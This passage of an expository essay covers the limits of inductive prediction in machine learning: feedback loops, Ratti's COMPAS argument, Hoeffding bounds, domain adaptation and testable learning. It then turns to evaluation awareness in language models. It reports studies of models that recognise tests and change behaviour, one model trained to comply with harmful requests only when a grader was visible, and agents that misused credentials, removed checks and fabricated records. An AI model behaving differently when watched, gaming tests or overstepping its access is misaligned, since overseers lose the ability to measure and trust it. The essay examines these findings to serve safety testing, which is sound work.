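- its first forecast is 30%, and 15% of people catch flu;
- its second forecast is 15%, and 22.5% catch flu;
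- its third forecast is 22.5%, and 18.75% catch flu.

The errors halve each year, and the forecasts approach 20%. Only a forecast of 20% comes true, since 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. If people react twice as strongly, the rate becomes 0.30 − p. A forecast of 30% then leads to no flu, and the next forecast of 0% leads to a rate of 30%. The office is wrong every year, although a steady forecast of 15% would have been right every year. The office can't learn how strongly people react from records made before the first forecast, because nobody was reacting to a forecast then.

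The office could treat its own forecast as one of the inputs. The relation between inputs and outcome would then stay the same, just as a rule that includes the date can cover a change of tariff without itself changing. But the forecast input never varied in the early records, so the office would have to experiment to learn its effect, or guess.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a court keeps a man in prison because a program predicts that he will reoffend, no one learns whether he would have reoffended if released. Later data will then show outcomes mainly for people the program rated low-risk, and a new program trained on those data has to extrapolate to everyone else.

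### Ratti's argument about an open future

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti accepts that people can respond unpredictably to policies, but his main objection to such predictions would apply even to accurate ones. His *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* divides a learner's assumptions into the uniformity of nature and "canons of inductive inference", his term for every choice that narrows down the possible rules, from the selection of data to the measure of success. He thinks debates about the ethics of machine learning concentrate on the canons and overlook uniformity.

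His example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. For Ratti, this was a dispute about canons. Designers could in principle choose different data or a different measure of fairness, although mathematical results show that no program can satisfy all the relevant measures at once. Whatever they choose, the program will still predict what a person will do from what similar people have done.

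Ratti sees no ethical harm in assuming that new cases will resemble old ones in the study of genes, where the assumption helps biologists predict and control what they study. People, however, look back on their past and decide whether they want to live differently, and they also make plans. Ratti argues that a program that treats the future as a repetition of the past leaves no room for either, and so erodes people's freedom to have an open future. A court could instead consider whether a defendant regrets the crime, how sincere his plans are, and what conditions, such as poverty, led to it. Ratti concludes that changing the canons would not be enough, and that anyone who wants to promote this freedom ought not to use machine learning in such settings.

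One difficulty is that he describes uniformity too strongly, since the same-rule assumption does not require people to repeat their past. It allows a man to change if one of the program's inputs, such as a new job, distinguishes him from those who reoffended. Regret and sincere plans could also be inputs if someone recorded them.

Ratti's alternatives may also rely on induction. A judge who releases a remorseful defendant because he is less likely to reoffend assumes that remorse will go with better conduct in this case as it has in others. The judge assumes uniformity as much as the program does, and his assumption is harder to check because no one has written it down. Ratti's argument is stronger if remorse matters for what a defendant deserves, not for what he will probably do. He makes this point too, arguing that a program like COMPAS turns a question about culpability into one about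 controlling crime. But that is an objection to basing the decision on any prediction, so it applies equally to a judge who predicts without a computer.

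## What a test before deployment can guarantee

People test a program before deployment to learn how it will handle future cases. How much they can conclude depends on what they assume about those cases. The strongest common assumption is that test cases and deployment cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Ten thousand test cases

Under this assumption, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an error rate measured on n cases is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). To find the margin for 95% confidence, we set this limit equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

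ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) ≈ √(3.69 / 2n).

For 10,000 cases, the margin ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier gets 3% of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1.6% and 4.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. An engineer who tests 50 copies of a network and keeps the best needs the inequality to hold for all 50 at once, which widens the margin to about 1.9 points.

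A margin of 1.4 points is far too wide for failures that could kill someone. A tester who sees no failures can set a tighter limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So a perfect record on 10,000 cases is compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, or about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. To rule out a rate above one in ten million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30 million cases without a failure.

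The test may also miss a rare kind of input. If one input in 10,000 has some unusual property, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 test cases has it.

By searching deliberately, developers can find rare failures that a random sample would miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that change tasks and environments to make a model misbehave, and adapt each new attempt to the model's last response. The agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost data. But the cases in such a search are not a random sample, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them, and a search that finds nothing gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

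### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Deployment inputs often come from somewhere new, as pictures from a camera trap at a new site do. The user may have thousands of these inputs before anyone has labelled them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what one can conclude from them. They call the training distribution the source and the deployment distribution the target. For every rule h in a class of candidates H,

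target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares how often candidate rules disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. For each pair of rules in H, we take the difference between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs on which they disagree. The largest such difference is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves, and we call that rule h*.

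The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that disagreement is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½d. h and h* can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

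Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 3% of current users' email. If ½d is 0.10 for a new user's email and λ is 0.02, the filter misclassifies at most 15% of the new user's email.

The tester can estimate d without labels by looking for a second program that tells source inputs from target inputs using only whether two candidate rules disagree on each input. If the best such program sorts 55% of each kind correctly, ½d is 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. If it sorts 80% of each kind correctly, ½d is 0.60 and the bound is nearly useless. Finding the best program is computationally infeasible for most classes of rules, and a search that stops too early underestimates d.

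The estimate also needs a correction for sample size. With m unlabelled inputs from each place and a class of VC dimension v, the correction at 95% confidence is 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln 40)/m). For straight lines in a plane, v is 3, and 10,000 inputs from each place give a correction of 32 percentage points. With a million from each, it falls to about 4 points. If the class is so flexible that v is as large as m, the correction always exceeds 100 points.

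### The part that needs labels

Unlabelled data cannot determine λ, because λ includes an error rate on the target. Suppose deployment pictures come from the same distribution as training pictures, so d is zero, and some candidate rule is perfect on the training distribution. If the labels keep their meaning, λ is 0. If someone swaps every label in deployment, any rule's source error and target error add up to 1, so λ is 1. The tester has the same labelled training pictures and the same unlabelled deployment pictures in both cases, so they cannot calculate which case they are in.

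Assuming that λ is small therefore means assuming that the rule stays the same, or nearly so, and that the candidates include a good approximation to it. This is why Ben-David and colleagues present their bound as relative to the best joint rule.

A small labelled sample from deployment can bound the error more tightly than a large unlabelled one. With 100 labelled cases drawn at random from the target, Hoeffding's inequality gives the target error to within 14 points, with no assumption about d or λ. That margin is less than half the correction for straight lines with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place.

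*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a learner without target labels needs more than the same-rule assumption. The two input distributions must also be close, and some candidate rule must do well on both. Two small examples show how learning fails when one of these conditions is missing.

- The training inputs are the even numbers up to a million, all labelled "yes", and the deployment inputs are the odd numbers. The candidates are thresholds such as "yes above 500,000", which cannot separate odd numbers from even ones, so d is almost zero. The odd numbers could all be "yes" or all be "no".
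- The training inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, all labelled "yes", and the deployment inputs are all above a million. The true rule is "yes below c", which is a candidate, so λ is zero. But c could lie below the deployment inputs or above them.

In each example, every number has one fixed label, so the same-rule assumption holds, and the learner has the same data whichever answer is right.

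Even when learning is possible, it can take many examples. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions, including a small class of rules that contains a perfect one. They also found settings where most of the examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect.

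### Learners that can refuse

Some learning algorithms have guarantees that hold only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced testable learning, in which the algorithm checks the data and may reject them. It must usually accept if the assumption is true. Whenever it accepts, the rule it learns must, with high probability, be nearly as accurate as the best rule in the class.

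A held-out test might show that a rule is wrong in 20% of cases, but it can't show whether another rule in the class would be wrong in only 5%. Testable learning certifies that comparison, but it still assumes that training and deployment data come from the same distribution.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, dropped that assumption. Their learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from deployment. It outputs either "reject" or "accept" with a classifier, and has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

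- if it accepts, the classifier's error rate in deployment is at most ε;
- if the deployment inputs follow the training distribution, it accepts.

The deployment inputs can follow any distribution, but the basic version assumes that one rule from a known class labels both the training and the deployment inputs correctly. Without that assumption, the error after acceptance can be as large as a multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no such learner can avoid depending on λ.

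A rejection doesn't show that the classifier would have failed. The learner must accept when the inputs have not shifted, but it may reject when they have, even if the shift is harmless.

One method can be illustrated in two dimensions. Suppose the true rule is a straight line through the origin that separates two labels, and the training data determine its angle to within one degree either way. The lines in that range disagree only about points inside two wedges, which cover 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin. The learner counts how many deployment inputs fall inside the wedges. It accepts if almost none do, because its labels are correct everywhere else, and rejects if half of them do.

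Another method compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. The learner rejects if the moments up to some degree differ much between training and deployment. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. The proof relies on the squared difference between two polynomials also being a polynomial. For example, the squared difference between x and 1 is x² − 2x + 1, and its average depends only on the averages of x and x². If these are the same in deployment as in training, so is the average squared difference, whatever else has changed. For the proof to cover a rule that is not a polynomial, the rule has to fit between two polynomials that are close together on average.

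The table gives running times for d input features. A linear rule separates two labels with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules through the origin | Bell curves and similar shapes | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All linear rules, if one is perfect | Bell curve | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Decision trees of size s | Independent fair coin tosses | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
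| Intersections of k linear rules | Bell curve or fair coin tosses | About d^O(k⁶/ε²) |

Certification is much harder than ordinary learning for some classes, such as the class of convex sets and the class of rules whose output never switches from "yes" to "no" when a feature increases. Known algorithms learn both in time exponential in roughly √d, where d is the number of features, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that also certifies its result needs time exponential in d.

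These results are still far from applying to photographs. With 100 features there are about 4.6 million moments of degree four or less. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ such moments. The proofs also require a training distribution with a known mathematical form, and nobody knows such a form for photographs.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

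Engineers can get a rougher estimate by training several copies of a network with different random seeds. They give the copies unlabelled deployment inputs and count how often two copies output different labels. When two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate can be higher, because both copies can give the same wrong label.

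The disagreement rate equals the error rate under one further condition, that the share of copies choosing each label matches how often that label is correct. Suppose 90% of the copies label a picture "cat" and 10% label it "dog", and that 90% of all pictures with this split are cats and the rest are dogs. Two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A randomly chosen copy is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%. But if only half of those pictures are cats and the rest are dogs, the copies still disagree 18% of the time and are wrong 50% of the time. Checking whether the condition holds in deployment requires labels for deployment data.

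Copies of a model trained in the same way tend to share their biases, so engineers can train a second model to give the same labels as the first on training inputs and different labels on deployment inputs. If the second model fits the training data but labels 30% of the deployment inputs differently, the training data do not determine the labels of that 30% for this kind of network.

This is close to the search for d, with one of the two rules held fixed. If the true rule is among the candidates, the first model's deployment error is at most its training error plus the largest increase in disagreement that any candidate achieves. Training the second model may not find that largest increase, so engineers get an estimate, not a guarantee. A flexible network can also make the estimate useless. If deployment pictures look different from training pictures, the second model can learn to recognise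 them and reverse all its labels on them, much as classifier g does after date t.

### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer individual inputs instead of rejecting a whole deployment. In the example of the line through the origin, it would answer outside the wedges and abstain inside them. Theorists call a strict version of this PQ learning. The learner outputs a classifier and a region where it may answer. It must make few errors on deployment inputs inside the region, and it must rarely abstain on inputs like those in training. Klivans and colleagues show that any method for PQ learning can be turned into the kind of learner they study, which can reject the whole deployment when the method would abstain too often. But researchers believe that PQ learning takes infeasibly long even for some very simple classes.

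A system can abstain when its scores for the top two labels are close. Under the i.i.d. assumption, engineers can count the errors among the cases it does answer and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound its error rate on such cases. The method is less reliable far from the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network's outputs become nearly linear there, so the gap between two scores usually keeps growing with distance, and the network appears most confident about the inputs least like its training data.

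### A condition missing from every test

None of these methods protects against a condition that is absent from every input the tester has. If the tester's "deployment" pictures all predate t, the tester cannot tell classifier f from classifier g. The distance d is small, and nothing in the pictures would make a learner refuse, even if it can.

Unlabelled pictures from after t would be of limited help. The rules f and g agree on every earlier picture and disagree on every later one, so if the candidates include both, ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. The tester could exclude rules like g, and d might then be small. But if g turned out to be right, there might be no remaining rule that does well both before and after t, and λ would then be large.

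A language model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and differently in use. It would be "saferous" in the sense of Ebtekar and colleagues, with "this looks like a test" as the condition that holds in training.

Estimates of rare failures also become unreliable if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real use. In 10,000 tests, only about 100 go unrecognised, and there is a 37% chance that none of them produces a failure. If none does, the tester would conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. But if the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in real use is 1%, or 100,000 failures in ten million uses. Only the 100 unrecognised tests were informative, and 100 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

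### How often models recognise tests

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked best on a small sample, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families.

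Such measurements depend on details unrelated to awareness. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores. Using one fixed set of questions for all models understated awareness by up to 0.08. The benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it.

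Counting how often models mention being tested in their transcripts can make their awareness of tests appear to fall when it is rising. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. From the first to the second, the rate at which the model recognized tests when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which it mentioned them spontaneously fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

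Newer models show more evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

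### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and it is hard to guess whether it will act better or worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI. They tested whether six models respect warnings while programming, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

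A model's interpretation of the test seems to explain much of this. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real cases. Still, OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its estimates of their failure rates were inaccurate.

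An experiment with two of Anthropic's models had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave them a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but this kind of result should worry testers most, because it suggests that the model behaves better when it expects to be measured.

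Training can also make a model behave badly under a particular condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Qi and others trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. On ordinary alignment tests the model did no worse than the standard version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the prompt included a notice that someone would grade the answer, and the model could see the grader, it complied with requests of that kind. A model that was harmless only when graded would be much harder to catch.

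Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues old conversations with identifying details removed, and another model simulates the responses of any tools. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The method also forecast misbehaviour well where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half. It beat a forecast based on the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons, and one based on deliberately difficult prompts in all four.

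This comes close to restoring the same-distribution assumption, but only for past users, and new models attract new uses. OpenAI also warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal that a setting is simulated. Later models may detect simulations that earlier ones did not.

### Inspecting the network

A model's internal activity can show that it recognizes a test even when its answers don't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six open-weight models from four families and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use in some of their layers.

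Anthropic inspects its own models in a similar way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the latest figures. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviews each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

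cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figure of 43% does not reveal whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would have made otherwise, so a reader can't tell in which direction to correct the audit's results.

Researchers can make that missing comparison by altering the model's internal activity. They find a pattern of activity that is stronger in tests than in real use, suppress it during a test, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is like changing the date on an old picture to see whether a classifier depends on it, except that they make the change inside the network. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and others checked the method on a known case. They trained a model to behave differently when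 it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

The results for models without such a planted rule are mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem found that strengthening or weakening test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and others found that what reasoning models write about being tested has little effect on what they do, so reading their reasoning is a poor substitute for intervening.

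If suppressing the pattern changes nothing, the model may behave the same way in and out of tests, or the researcher may have found only part of how the network represents a test. Outside testers usually cannot use this method because they lack access to the network's internals. The method also works only for a condition that someone has already specified.
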